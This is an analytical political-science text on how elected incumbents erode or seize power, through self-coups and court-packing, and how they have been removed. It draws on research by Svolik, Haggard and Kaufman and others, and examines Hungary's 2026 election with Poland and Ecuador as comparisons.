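Court rulings also make the boundary hard to draw. Chin and Wright do not count the extension of Evo Morales's rule in Bolivia in 2017 because the courts approved it, although voters had rejected the change in a referendum the year before. Deferring to judges is a simple rule to apply, but it fails where the leader chose them, as in Venezuela.

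### Success rates and missing failures

Incumbents who try to extend or expand their power seem to succeed far more often than soldiers who try to remove them. Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coups. In a thesis, Zhu counts 64 successes in 83 autocoup attempts, or 77 percent.

The rate varies sharply with the method.

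| Method of staying in office, 1945–2023 | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Abolishing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Becoming leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying or cancelling elections | 8 | 8 |
| Refusing to accept defeat | 3 | 0 |
| All other methods | 18 | 13 |

The most flagrant violations nearly always succeeded. Zhu concludes that success depends less on how far a leader departs from the law than on how firmly the leader already controls the army, courts and legislature. A ruler who can declare himself president for life already faces little opposition. Leaders who refused to accept defeat had allowed a real election and lost it, which suggests their control was weaker.

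Chin and Wright find that when self-coups fail, it is usually because both party leaders and the military defect. Pion-Berlin and colleagues put most weight on the military. Elected leaders rarely stay in office long after a failed self-coup. Chin and Wright know of only one who held on for more than a year and finished his term, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic. After a flawed election in 1994, he had to accept a new one in 1996 in which he could not stand.

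These success rates are probably too high, because leaders who give up after a private refusal don't appear in the data. Zhu's 77 percent would fall to 50 percent, about the rate for ordinary coups, if 45 more attempts had failed without being recorded between 1945 and 2023, which is fewer than one a year worldwide.

The success rate of ordinary coups also depends on whether early failures are counted. The Cline Center's totals imply that 54 percent of attempts succeeded, but only 41 percent if conspiracies that never reached an attempt count as failures. A fair comparison with self-coups would need a similar list of abandoned self-coups, and none exists. Incumbents may still have a real advantage because they already command the state, but the published rates are not enough to estimate its size.

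Zhu also compared Polity democracy scores after autocoups and ordinary coups. Scores fell after both, but within two years they had typically recovered after ordinary coups and not after autocoups. Four in five ordinary coups took place in countries that were not democracies, so a return to the earlier score was often a return to dictatorship, and the faster recovery does not mean that coups are less harmful to democracies. In a statistical analysis meant mainly as an illustration, Goldsmith finds that foreign economic aid tends to make competitive elections less likely after a self-coup, but not after an ordinary coup.

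### How regimes have ended since 1789

Self-coups are a small part of the history of political change. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and other territories between 1789 and 2016, and how each one ended. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. A new regime therefore begins whenever those rules change substantially, even if one dictatorship replaces another.

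Coups of all kinds ended more of these regimes than anything else. The next largest category was "other guided transformation", in which the people in charge changed the rules themselves, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or granting a colony self-rule. Self-coups, which have their own category, were much rarer than either and ranked below wars between states, foreign interventions and popular uprisings. Djuve and colleagues say that coders often struggled to separate self-coups from other changes that incumbents directed, so the self-coup total partly reflects how the coders classified these cases.

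Gradual takeovers are even harder to classify. The researchers divide Benito Mussolini's rise in Italy into two regime changes. The first came on 29 October 1922, when the king asked him to form a government after years of Fascist violence. The second came in November 1923, when a new electoral law promised a large majority of seats to any party that came first with at least a quarter of the vote. Mussolini broke few formal rules on either date, so a researcher looking for a single illegal act might miss both.

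How finely researchers divide history also changes the count. In an older dataset, Iran from 1925 to 1979 is one regime, while Djuve and colleagues end one regime with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another with the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while the older dataset has 487. They probably still miss some. A second coder who went through Bolivia's history overlooked two coups in the 1930s that the first coder had found in only one source.

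Regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features were the most likely to end through coups or incumbent-led changes. Coups were common in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, with quieter periods between. The decline since then may therefore be temporary, and a return of coups could lower the incumbents' share of democratic breakdowns even if leaders were no more restrained.

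## Why voters, legislatures and foreign governments let incumbents do it

A leader who weakens the checks on executive power needs voters to re-elect them, legislators to pass the laws or look away, and foreign governments not to impose penalties harsh enough to stop them. Researchers have explanations for each group's behaviour, some with much better evidence than others.

### The voter's trade-off

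In the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was taking over Venezuela's courts and legislature, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed in surveys that democracy was the best system despite its problems. Many of them also voted for Chávez. Svolik argues that neither ignorance nor indifference to democracy explains such votes. Voters in Venezuela, Hungary and Turkey had several elections in which to notice what their leaders were doing, and opposition parties and journalists talked about it constantly. These voters also seemed to care about democracy, at least by the usual survey questions.

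Svolik argues that voters care about other things besides democracy, and that an election often forces them to choose. Someone who depended on Chávez's welfare programmes could punish him for packing a court only by voting for a party that might end those programmes.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, put this into a formula. With a single policy issue, the value a voter places on a candidate is

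U = −α(x − p)² − δM

Here x is the policy the voter likes best, p is the candidate's policy, and α is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate does something undemocratic and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter penalizes that. The full version sums the policy term over several issues.

Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, with the incumbent at 7 and the challenger at 3. A voter's utility falls with the square of the distance to a candidate's policy, weighted by α = 1, and by a further δ = 8 if the candidate undermines democracy. If both candidates respect democracy, everyone above 5 votes for the incumbent. If the incumbent packs a court, a voter at 5.5 values the incumbent at −2.25 − 8 = −10.25 and the challenger at −6.25, and so switches to the challenger. A voter at 8 values the incumbent at −1 − 8 = −9 and the challenger at −25, and so stays. The break-even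 point is the midpoint between the candidates plus δ / [2α(p₁ − p₂)], where p₁ and p₂ are the incumbent's and the challenger's policies. Here it is 5 + 1 = 6, so only voters between 5 and 6 defect.

How much court-packing hurts an incumbent depends on how many voters are near the middle. If voters are spread evenly along the political scale, 10 percent of them defect and the incumbent's share drops from 50 to 40 percent. If 60 percent of voters sit at the two ends and the rest are spread evenly, only 4 percent defect. Suppose the packed court then tilts the rules in the incumbent's favor, adding 5 points. The incumbent loses with 45 percent in the evenly spread electorate and wins with 51 percent in the polarized one. Every voter in both electorates dislikes the court-packing equally, so a leader can get away with it even if no supporter favors authoritarian rule.

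*When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, an early draft of Svolik's theory, models an incumbent who chooses how much to manipulate an election. The amount that best serves the incumbent rises with polarization. It is zero only when enough voters are exactly midway between the candidates, because those voters have no policy reason to forgive manipulation. Leaders therefore gain by increasing polarization. Svolik quotes Chávez's plan for the 2012 campaign, which called for "repolarization" between "we, the patriots, and they, the traitors".

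### What the experiments found

People tend to give the socially acceptable answer when asked whether they support democracy, so Svolik and his collaborators showed them hypothetical candidates with randomly varied positions. An undemocratic position was only one item in a profile, which made it harder for people to guess what the researchers were studying.

A nationally representative survey in Venezuela in late 2016 asked people to choose between candidates who differed in age, children, favourite sport, economic policy and plans for the electoral system. When both candidates promised impartial members for the Supreme Court and the electoral commission, about 42 percent chose the right-wing candidate, who would close Chávez's welfare programmes. That candidate's support rose 17 points when only the left-wing candidate proposed to leave the biased court and commission as they were, and fell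 13 points when only the right-wing candidate did. Svolik estimates that an undemocratic candidate would have needed an unfair advantage of about 9 points to win anyway. Support shifted most among people near the centre and hardly at all on the far left. Svolik warns that this comparison is less reliable because almost no one on the far left supported the right-wing candidate to begin with.

The Turkish version tested proposals to fire government employees who did not back the candidate's party and to replace judges who seemed biased against it. Svolik does not give a separate figure for Turkey, but reports that across the three countries an undemocratic candidate lost up to 35 percent of the vote. The losses were smaller where the candidates were further apart on policy.

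In the most detailed study, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 people in the United States in August and September 2018 to make 16 choices each between candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates supported gerrymandering, closing polling stations in the other party's areas, ignoring unfavourable court rulings or prosecuting journalists. Taking such a position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50.0 to 38.3 percent. But the candidates' profiles were random, so many had unlikely combinations of party and policy. In match-ups that resembled real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points. When the undemocratic candidate came from their own party and the alternative from the other, about 13 percent of respondents were willing to vote for the other party's candidate.

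Voters who saw little policy difference between the candidates punished undemocratic positions at about four times the rate of those who saw a large one. Only independents and people who merely lean towards a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat an undemocratic candidate from either side. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own party's undemocratic candidates. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than attacks on democracy. The attacks they tolerated most were bans on rallies and rule by executive order, which is a small-scale form of executive aggrandizement.

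A 3.5-point penalty in vote share is worth 7 points of margin, because each vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. The popular-vote margin was under 5 points in each of the last three American presidential elections. Graham and Svolik call the public's ability to act as a check strikingly limited, but a penalty of this size would decide close races. It would not change the result in safe seats, and Graham and Svolik conclude the same about states where one party dominates. This calculation assumes voters see one democratic candidate and one undemocratic one. In a polarized country, each side usually believes the other is the threat to democracy, and then the penalties roughly cancel.

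Two real elections also suggest that few voters abandon their party over violations of democratic norms. In 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in Montana's special election for Congress, assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on the day. Only voters in politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte, and he won. In 2024, Kamala Harris built much of her presidential campaign on defending democracy and courted moderate Republicans. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Republicans made up almost exactly the same share of her voters as of Joe Biden's in 2020. Voters were also angry with incumbents that year, so her defeat is weak evidence of what a similar campaign could do in a better year.

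Supporters may not regard their leader's actions as undemocratic. Some researchers think such voters hold a majoritarian idea of democracy, in which courts should not get in the way of election winners. Graham and Svolik had the same respondents rate the practices some weeks earlier, and the vast majority recognized them as undemocratic. That answers the objection for the survey, where nobody defended the practices to respondents, but not for Hungary, where the government had a reasonable-sounding defence for each change and owned much of the press that explained it.

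### Does polarization actually end democracies?

Polarization does not seem to make voters forgive everything an incumbent does. Kaftan and Bormann point out in *Polarization, Fragmentation, and Democratic Deconsolidation in Interwar Europe* that few of today's highly polarized democracies have failed outright. Attempts to stop a transfer of power failed in the United States and Brazil. Of the four EU members whose democracies came under threat, Kaftan and Bormann judge that only Hungary's suffered permanent damage. Hungarian voters have since removed Orbán.

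Kaufman lists 24 democracies that declined significantly, 12 of which became electoral autocracies. Because the list includes only countries already in decline, that share overstates the danger for a democracy that is merely polarized. Nobody has a good estimate of that danger, partly because researchers disagree about what to measure.

Much of the recent work is about affective polarization, meaning how strongly people dislike the other party. Kaftan and Bormann cite several American experiments that found no evidence that this dislike changes people's political choices. Svolik's formula includes policy distance but not dislike, so these results count less against it than against the popular version of the argument, in which partisan hatred is to blame and teaching people to get along would protect democracy.

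Kaftan and Bormann collected the positions of 461 parties and alliances in 129 elections across 25 European democracies between 1919 and 1939, a period when many democracies failed. Democracy declined where parties were very far apart, as Svolik would expect, but also where they were very close together, especially when there were few parties. When voters cannot tell the parties apart, they cannot hold anyone to account, and politicians find it easier to collude. This fits some modern cases, such as the pact between the leaders of Nicaragua's two main parties that opened the way for Daniel Ortega.

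Kaftan and Bormann also shift some of the blame from voters to politicians. Parties that are far apart struggle to form stable governments, which tempts leaders to rule by decree, and each side becomes more afraid of what the other will do in office. Their evidence is observational, and interwar democracies fell to soldiers and kings as well as to elected leaders, so it doesn't test Svolik's account of incumbents directly. It does suggest that voter tolerance is only part of the explanation, because it affects how much a leader can get away with, but the leader must still decide to try.

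### How leaders get a compliant legislature

In Haggard and Kaufman's theory, polarization weakens the centre and lets an autocratic leader win office. The leader then gains control of the legislature, and finally removes checks in small steps, each of which makes the next easier. They base the theory on Bolivia, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Greece, Hungary, Nicaragua, North Macedonia, Poland, Russia, Serbia, Turkey, Ukraine, the United States, Venezuela and Zambia. They chose these 16 from 29 countries whose Liberal Democracy Index had fallen significantly from its peak, keeping those that had also declined on at least two other measures.

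Most of these leaders did not begin with overwhelming support. Those in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Hungary, Russia and Venezuela won an outright majority of the popular vote, and those in Brazil and Ecuador won one in a runoff. Elsewhere, the electoral system or a divided opposition let leaders take power without a majority of the vote. Poland's Law and Justice party won 37.6 percent of the vote in 2015 and 51 percent of the seats in the lower house, after a new liberal party split the centre.

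Presidents who faced a hostile legislature could try to bypass it with a constituent assembly, as Chávez did. Rafael Correa and Evo Morales copied him in Ecuador and Bolivia. In Ecuador the electoral council, under pressure from Correa, removed 57 legislators who had tried to block the referendum on convening the assembly. In Bolivia, Morales's opponents controlled the Senate and insisted that the assembly decide everything by a two-thirds majority. After violent clashes and international mediation he had to compromise, and the new constitution gave him less power than he wanted. Of the three presidents, Morales met the strongest resistance in the legislature and gained the least, though the comparison is rough.

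A captured legislature stops investigating the executive and confirms loyalists as judges and election officials. It can also change the constitution, which happened in 12 of the 16 countries. Only Zambia's ruling party approved a state of emergency. In *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) describe a milder version in the United States during Trump's first term, when a compliant Senate confirmed his judges and did not intervene as he tested the limits on his authority.

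To explain why American legislators give away their own power, Haggard and Kaufman stress the fear of losing a primary election, the party's internal contest for its nomination. Members who cross a popular leader risk their seats, and polarization makes the leader's voters less forgiving. In 2017 House Republicans were warning Trump not to interfere with the inquiry into Russian election meddling, but in December 2019 none of them voted to impeach him for pressing Ukraine to investigate Biden.

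The evidence for the legislative mechanism is weaker than the cases suggest. Legislative oversight declined in 15 of the 16 countries Haggard and Kaufman studied, but they picked those countries using V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which includes its index of legislative oversight, so some decline was bound to appear. They also acknowledge that they studied only countries that backslid. Prime ministers in Britain and many other parliamentary democracies nearly always control the legislature, and most never try to entrench themselves, so legislative control can't be sufficient to cause backsliding.

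Haggard and Kaufman think incumbents probably need a legislative majority to erode democracy. This holds for aggrandizement but not for self-coups, which leaders tend to attempt when they lack a majority.

### Why small steps are hard to oppose

Removing checks in small steps makes the danger hard to see, even for specialists. In 2001 Michael McFaul, a political scientist who later became US ambassador to Moscow and a persistent critic of Vladimir Putin, argued that no significant actor in Russia yet had a major incentive to abandon elections and the constitution. In 2004 two other scholars described Russia as a multiparty democracy whose abuses were no worse than those of other middle-income countries. Haggard and Kaufman date Russia's return to autocracy to 2000, before either assessment.

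Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, treat this uncertainty as the opposition's central problem. When a president uses a decree to get around the legislature, the opposition can let it pass and discover later that it was the first step of a takeover. Or it can fight an ordinary power struggle as if democracy were at stake, which wastes its resources and gives the president an excuse to go further.

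Groups that agree about the facts may still fail to act together because they stand to lose different amounts. Let p be the chance that the leader intends a takeover, L the loss from ignoring a real threat and C the loss from resisting a harmless reform. Resisting makes sense when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means p is greater than C / (C + L). For an opposition party with L = 4 and C = 1, the threshold is 20 percent. For a business association whose members depend on government contracts, C might be 6, which raises the threshold to 60 percent if L is still 4. If everyone puts the chance at 40 percent, only the party protests. A leader who moves slowly can keep p below the threshold of the groups that matter most.

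In 2003, many of Turkey's generals suspected Erdoğan of wanting to dismantle the secular constitution. All the four-star generals discussed it at a secret meeting that December but could not agree on what to do. Twenty days later they invited him to a briefing and asked what he had meant in 1996, when he compared democracy to a streetcar that you leave at your stop.

In a comparison of five countries, Cleary and Öztürk divide the opposition's tactics into moderate and radical. Moderate tactics aim to stop a particular measure, through lawsuits, parliamentary votes, protests against a law or electoral alliances. Radical tactics aim to remove the leader without an election, through a coup, a boycott meant to provoke a crisis or a court case to ban the governing party. Cleary and Öztürk expect oppositions to start with moderate tactics, because the next election looks winnable, and to turn to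 radical ones after losing a second election.

| Country | Opposition after the leader's second election victory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela under Chávez | Radical from 2002 | Incumbent takeover |
| Turkey under Erdoğan | Radical in 2008–2010 and 2015–2016 | Incumbent takeover |
| Thailand under Thaksin Shinawatra | Radical in 2006 | Army removed the leader |
| Bolivia under Morales | Moderate until 2019, then radical | Morales resigned after the army commander urged him to go |
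| Ecuador under Correa | Moderate throughout | Correa left office in 2017 and democracy survived |

Cleary and Öztürk conclude that moderate opposition allows time for the leader to become unpopular, while a failed attempt to remove the leader makes the leader stronger. The failed coups in Venezuela and Turkey fit this well. In Thailand the coup succeeded, and democracy broke down anyway.

The pattern could also have a different cause. Oppositions are more likely to turn to desperate measures against more dangerous leaders, who are also more likely to end democracy whatever the opposition does. Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Sticking to elections may not protect an opposition either. Turkey's main opposition party has done so since 2017 and won several, but the courts still jailed its presidential candidate. And in Bolivia, where Cleary and Öztürk thought autocracy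 was the likely result, Morales's party won a new election in October 2020. Their advice still seems sound as a default, since radical tactics brought the opposition little in any of the five countries, but it is less help to an opposition that can no longer win an election.

### Foreign governments punish coups more than laws

Soldiers who overthrow an elected government can expect a response from abroad under established rules. Since the 1980s American law has barred most aid to a country after a military coup against an elected leader. The African Union suspends member states after unconstitutional changes of government. Neither response is automatic. In 2013 the Obama administration avoided deciding whether the Egyptian army had staged a coup, which let much of the aid continue.

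Foreign governments have rules for responding to military coups, but no comparable rule for a parliament that enlarges a constitutional court. In 2020 Guinea's president Alpha Condé used a new constitution to run for a third term, and the African Union did not suspend the country. It suspended Guinea within days when soldiers removed him in September 2021. The African Union's charter on democracy condemns constitutional changes that prevent an alternation of power, but the organization did not enforce it against Condé.

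The European Union has also struggled to act against such governments. Under Article 7 of its treaty, member states can suspend a government's voting rights, but only if all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018, and Poland's government promised to block it. Haggard and Kaufman argue that the absence of violence in Hungary gave other governments an excuse to tolerate Orbán. They also write, in a post for the IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, that Poland and Hungary were both masters at exploiting ambiguity to avoid European censure. The EU froze several billion euros of funds for Hungary in December 2022, twelve years after Orbán returned to power.

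If coups bring sanctions and court-packing does not, people who want power should prefer court-packing, and they may have switched to it for that reason. This applies best to presidents, who can choose between the two. Fujimori closed Peru's congress by force in 1992 and had to accept an early election to win back foreign support. Chávez and Correa used referendums to get rid of their congresses and faced no such pressure.

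The argument that deterring coups leads to more incumbent takeovers is much weaker for soldiers, because a general deterred by sanctions does not usually become an elected prime minister. Treisman's figures support this, since the risk of a coup fell sharply while the risk of a takeover stayed within its historical range. Fewer coups may still encourage takeovers indirectly, because a president who no longer fears the army has one less reason to be careful.

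Illegal attacks by elected leaders on courts, legislatures and elections seem to have become more common in the past decade, although under the sanctions argument they should have become rarer. Foreign governments do not reliably punish self-coups. In 2023, two years after Kais Saied closed Tunisia's parliament, the EU signed an agreement with him that offered money in return for help with migration. Leaders also have reasons at home to prefer legal methods, since judges and officers find it easier to refuse an illegal order than a statute. Sanctions have probably influenced how some presidents concentrated power, but there is little evidence that they increased the number who tried.

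### Why age protects against coups and perhaps not against incumbents

If voters, legislators and foreign governments all have lasting reasons to tolerate an incumbent's takeover, a democracy's age alone should not protect it from one. This fits Svolik's estimates that the annual risk of a coup falls from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after some two decades of democracy, while the risk of an executive takeover shows no decline.

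Coups and incumbent takeovers are both more likely in poor countries and stagnant economies, but their other causes differ. Coups are most likely where the army has ruled before, and the memory of that presumably fades. Takeovers are more common in new democracies with a presidential constitution or rich natural resources, neither of which goes away as the democracy ages.

Incumbents therefore account for more of the danger as a democracy gets older, even if they become no more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk of an incumbent takeover is 1 percent at every age. In a new democracy, takeovers would account for about a quarter of a combined risk of about 4 percent a year. After twenty years, they would account for two-thirds of a combined risk that had fallen to 1.5 percent.

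Svolik's finding concerns the effect of a democracy's age when other things are equal. Old democracies are mostly rich, so Norway can still be less likely to lose its democracy to a prime minister than a country that held its first free election last year. About twenty wealthy democracies lasted from 1958 to 2008 without an incumbent takeover, a record of about 1,000 country-years. If the risk in each had been 1 in 100 a year, the chance of such a record would be less than 1 in 20,000. This calculation makes wealthy democracies look safer than they are because it counts only those that survived. Venezuela also became a democracy in 1958, was then about as rich as much of Western Europe, and lost its democracy under Chávez and Maduro. But its wealth came from oil, which is one of the conditions that Svolik associates with takeovers.

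The finding of no decline may also mean only that there was too little data to detect one. Svolik counts 27 takeovers in 220 years, and only some of those happened in democracies more than twenty years old.

The strength of a country's institutions may matter more than their age. Haggard and Kaufman divided their 16 cases into five that began as liberal democracies and eleven that began as electoral democracies, which hold free elections but have weaker courts and civil liberties. In their data, eight of the eleven fell into autocracy and none of the five did. V-Dem has since reclassified Hungary as an autocracy, which raises the second count to one of five. A gap as large as the revised one would come up by chance about 8 percent of the time. The gap also has a mechanical explanation, since liberal democracies start with higher scores and can lose more before they count as autocracies.

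Democracy in the United States has declined a great deal, though V-Dem still counted the country as a democracy at the end of 2025. It is among the oldest and richest democracies, and it had strong courts and a free press when the decline began. The data from which Svolik estimated the risks include no similar case before 2008.

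## Entrenchment and how incumbents have been removed

A ruler is entrenched when ordinary means, above all elections, can no longer remove them. A leader can take over many institutions without becoming entrenched. Viktor Orbán filled Hungary's Constitutional Court with his own appointees and rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, but he still lost an election and left office. Venezuela's government stayed in power after apparently losing the 2024 election. Until an incumbent loses an election, outsiders can only guess whether the incumbent is entrenched.

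A run of election victories is weak evidence that an incumbent is entrenched. Suppose an incumbent has the same probability p of winning each election, with p = 1 meaning full entrenchment. The average number of wins before the first defeat is p / (1 − p), which is one if p is 0.5, three if p is 0.75, and nineteen (76 years of four-year terms) if p is 0.95. But an incumbent with p = 0.75 wins three elections in a row 42 percent of the time, and one with p = 0.95 does so 86 percent of the time, so three wins barely distinguish a tilted contest from a nearly closed one. Orbán won three elections under his own rules and lost the fourth. Real elections do not have fixed odds, but his record in 2022 was weaker evidence of permanence than it seemed.

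### Hungary's election of April 2026

Hungarians voted on 12 April 2026 under the electoral law Fidesz passed in 2011. The vote counts below come from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), and the seat counts come from bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). The last column shows roughly what a purely proportional system with the same 5 percent threshold would have produced.

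| Party | List votes | Share of votes | Seats (of 199) | Share of seats | Seats if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza (Péter Magyar) | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 141 | 70.9% | 109 |
| Fidesz–KDNP (Orbán) | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 52 | 26.1% | 79 |
| Our Homeland (far right) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 6 | 3.0% | 11 |

In 2026, Orbán's party, Fidesz, received about 600,000 fewer votes than in 2022 but nearly 200,000 more than in 2014, when it won two-thirds of the seats. The larger change was that opposition voters had mostly united behind one party. Tisza received 87 percent of the votes cast against Fidesz, whereas the biggest opposition alliance in 2014 received less than half. This mattered because a divided side is at a disadvantage in single-round districts.

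Turnout was 79.6 percent, the highest since the end of communism and about ten points higher than in 2022. Javier Corrales told Gultasli that oppositions in such countries nearly always need a surge of new voters to win, because incumbents work hard to persuade people that voting is pointless. He also said that opposition parties usually quarrel and split when they face a strongman.

Unusually for an opposition leader, Magyar had spent two decades around Fidesz as a diplomat and state-company executive, and had been married to Orbán's justice minister, Judit Varga. In early 2024 it emerged that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, Varga left politics, and Magyar broke with the party. He campaigned against corruption and failing public services, using social media and long tours of towns and villages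 where the pro-government press had little competition. He could also talk to disappointed Fidesz voters as one of their own, which the left-wing parties had never managed.

Tisza would have won a majority under almost any electoral system, but the 2011 law gave it a constitutional majority. A proportional count would have left Magyar 24 seats short of two-thirds. With 109 seats he could have formed a government but could not have changed the constitution or any of the cardinal laws, and a Budget Council loyal to Orbán could have vetoed his budget. CEPA's *Operation Cleansing Fire Singes Orban Allies* also attributes the speed of the subsequent changes to the two-thirds majority. Orbán's electoral law thus undid the protection his constitution gave to his other laws and appointees.

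Orbán conceded on election night. He had lost by more than 900,000 votes, a margin that would have been hard to hide or dispute, but nobody outside his circle knows whether he considered trying to do so.

### What outlasted Orbán

Appointees and laws can outlast the leader who put them in place. On election night Magyar called on eight office-holders to resign by 31 May. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee lists them as the president of the republic, the prosecutor general, and the heads of the Constitutional Court, the Supreme Court, the National Office for the Judiciary, the State Audit Office, the Competition Authority and the Media Council. Verfassungsblog reported in May that none had resigned. The July constitutional amendment removed the president and the head of the Constitutional Court, and the prosecutor general later gave in to repeated calls to resign.

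Much of what is known about the rest comes from *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, Gizińska's August analysis for the Polish think tank OSW.

| Area | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | Four of 15 judges left, and parliament elected five new ones | Up to ten judges from the Orbán years |
| Supreme Court | Judges gained a larger role in nominating its president | András Zs. Varga, its president since Orbán's time |
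| Cardinal laws | Public finance, state assets and farmland sales moved to ordinary law | Other subjects still need a two-thirds vote |
| Budget | The Budget Council lost its veto | A deficit that the European Commission forecast at 6.2 percent of GDP |
| Constitution and elections | Prime ministers may serve eight years at most | The 2011 constitution, much amended, and the 2011 electoral law, which the government planned to change |
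| University foundations | Mathias Corvinus Collegium, which trained Fidesz's elite, lost its special status | In August the government had announced plans to abolish the others |

Tisza's majority elected the five new constitutional judges in September (Gábor 2026, *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott a tiszás többség*). One of them is Nóra Chronowski, the lawyer who had defended President Sulyok's removal that summer. In November, the judges chose Pál Sonnevend as the court's president (Gábor 2026, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új elnökét*). The court is less influenced by Orbán than it was, but one party's supermajority chose five of its members, as was the case with Orbán's judges.

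The Supreme Court shows how long an appointee can stay in office. In early December six members of the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, asked the new president of the republic, András Baka, to start the removal of the court's president, Varga, which needs a two-thirds vote in parliament. Portfolio's *Rendkívüli ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András* (2026) reports that the six consider Varga unworthy of the office and that he has called an extraordinary meeting for 9 December. Baka, who must respond to the request, headed the same court until Orbán's majority cut his term short.

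Hungary's eight-year limit on prime ministers counts past terms, so it bars Viktor Orbán, who has served 20 years. He lost power once before, in 2002, and returned in 2010 much better prepared. The limit prevents another return and, although it doesn't name him, is widely understood to be aimed at him.

Funding changed faster than personnel under the new government. It announced that it would end state advertising in the foundation that held hundreds of pro-Orbán outlets, and The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* reports that many outlets in his allies' media empire are cutting back drastically. Brussels had also been withholding €16.4 billion in EU money from Orbán's government. The EU lifted its budget measures against Hungary in October, according to Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026), and has unlocked €4.2 billion, according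 to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

### Poland and Ecuador

Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in the October 2023 election after eight years in government, although it won more votes than any other party. It took 35.4 percent of the vote and 194 of the 460 seats in the lower house, while three opposition alliances together won 248. Turnout was a record of about 74 percent. Poland elects this house proportionally, so the opposition could run as three separate lists and form a coalition after the vote. In Hungary, running separately would probably have given Orbán another term.

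The Polish system also gave the winners much less power. Law and Justice never had the votes to change the constitution, but it had filled the Constitutional Tribunal, and its ally Andrzej Duda was president. The new coalition under Donald Tusk lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. Duda blocked or delayed its efforts to repair the courts, and in 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the election to succeed him. The IACL-AIDC Blog cites Poland as its example of officials from a defeated regime obstructing the next government. Hungary's opposition needed a far larger margin to win, but could then remove many more of the obstacles.

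Rafael Correa left Ecuador's presidency in 2017 without losing an election. He had paid for social programmes and public jobs with oil money, and his support fell along with the oil price in 2015. Tax proposals and the abolition of term limits set off nationwide protests. Correa agreed not to stand in 2017 and endorsed Lenín Moreno, his former vice-president, probably expecting to return four years later.

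Moreno won, then turned against Correa. He lifted restrictions on the press and civil society, and in February 2018 he held a referendum in which 63 percent of voters backed restoring term limits. The referendum also created a transitional council, which dismissed the entire Constitutional Court, so Ecuador's repair of its institutions was no gentler than Hungary's. When Correa flew back to campaign against the referendum, voters threw eggs and tomatoes at him. In 2020 a court convicted him in absentia of bribery and sentenced him to eight years in prison. He lives in Belgium, which has granted him asylum.

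Correa had built a very strong presidency, and its powers belonged to whoever held the office, so his plan depended on his successor's loyalty. Vladimir Putin took a similar risk with Dmitry Medvedev and succeeded, but Putin had kept his own hold on the security services.

### Five democracies that survived

In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell used V-Dem data to look for cases like Ecuador's. They began with 75 completed episodes of decline in democracies since 1900, of which only ten ended with the democracy intact. They then dropped episodes that lasted under three years, most of which were too short to be executive aggrandizement, and two more that they judged from the historical record to be something else. This left five cases of democratic survival, and they matched each with the breakdown closest in starting year and starting democracy score.

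| Survived | How the incumbent lost power | Matched breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–1975 | Indira Gandhi called an election after ruling by emergency decree, and lost | Sri Lanka, 1970–1983 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–2018 | Boyko Borisov fell after corruption scandals and protests | India, 2000–2017 |
| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | Correa's chosen successor turned on him | Turkey, 2005–2013 |
| South Korea, 2008–2014 | Parliament impeached Park Geun-hye over corruption | Hungary, 2006–2018 |
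| Slovenia, 2011–2021 | Janez Janša lost an election after scandals | Hungary, 2006–2018 |

The leaders in both groups used much the same methods, targeting the press and civil society first. Williamson and colleagues argue that the incumbents' own errors explain the different outcomes, and call this pattern "resilience by mistake". In all five democracies that survived, corruption or economic mismanagement led to protests, and the leaders then overestimated their popularity and underestimated the courts or the legislature. Where democracy broke down, leaders avoided such crises or deflected the blame onto minorities and foreigners.

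Fatal errors are easiest to recognize after an incumbent has lost office. Erdoğan's handling of the 2013 Gezi Park protests would be counted as one if he had fallen. By the study's dates, democracy had also stopped declining in India, South Korea and Ecuador two to four years before the incumbent lost power. The errors may explain why those democracies recovered, but something else had already stopped the decline.

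One likely explanation is the number of seats the incumbent's party held. Park and her predecessor had slim majorities and Janša never had a majority, while Orbán had enough seats to amend the constitution from his first month. Correa is the exception, since his party dominated the legislature. Nine cases matched on two variables cannot settle this, and some of the matched cases are odd. Hungary's episode begins in 2006, under the Socialists, and Bulgaria's decline falls within the data's margin of error.

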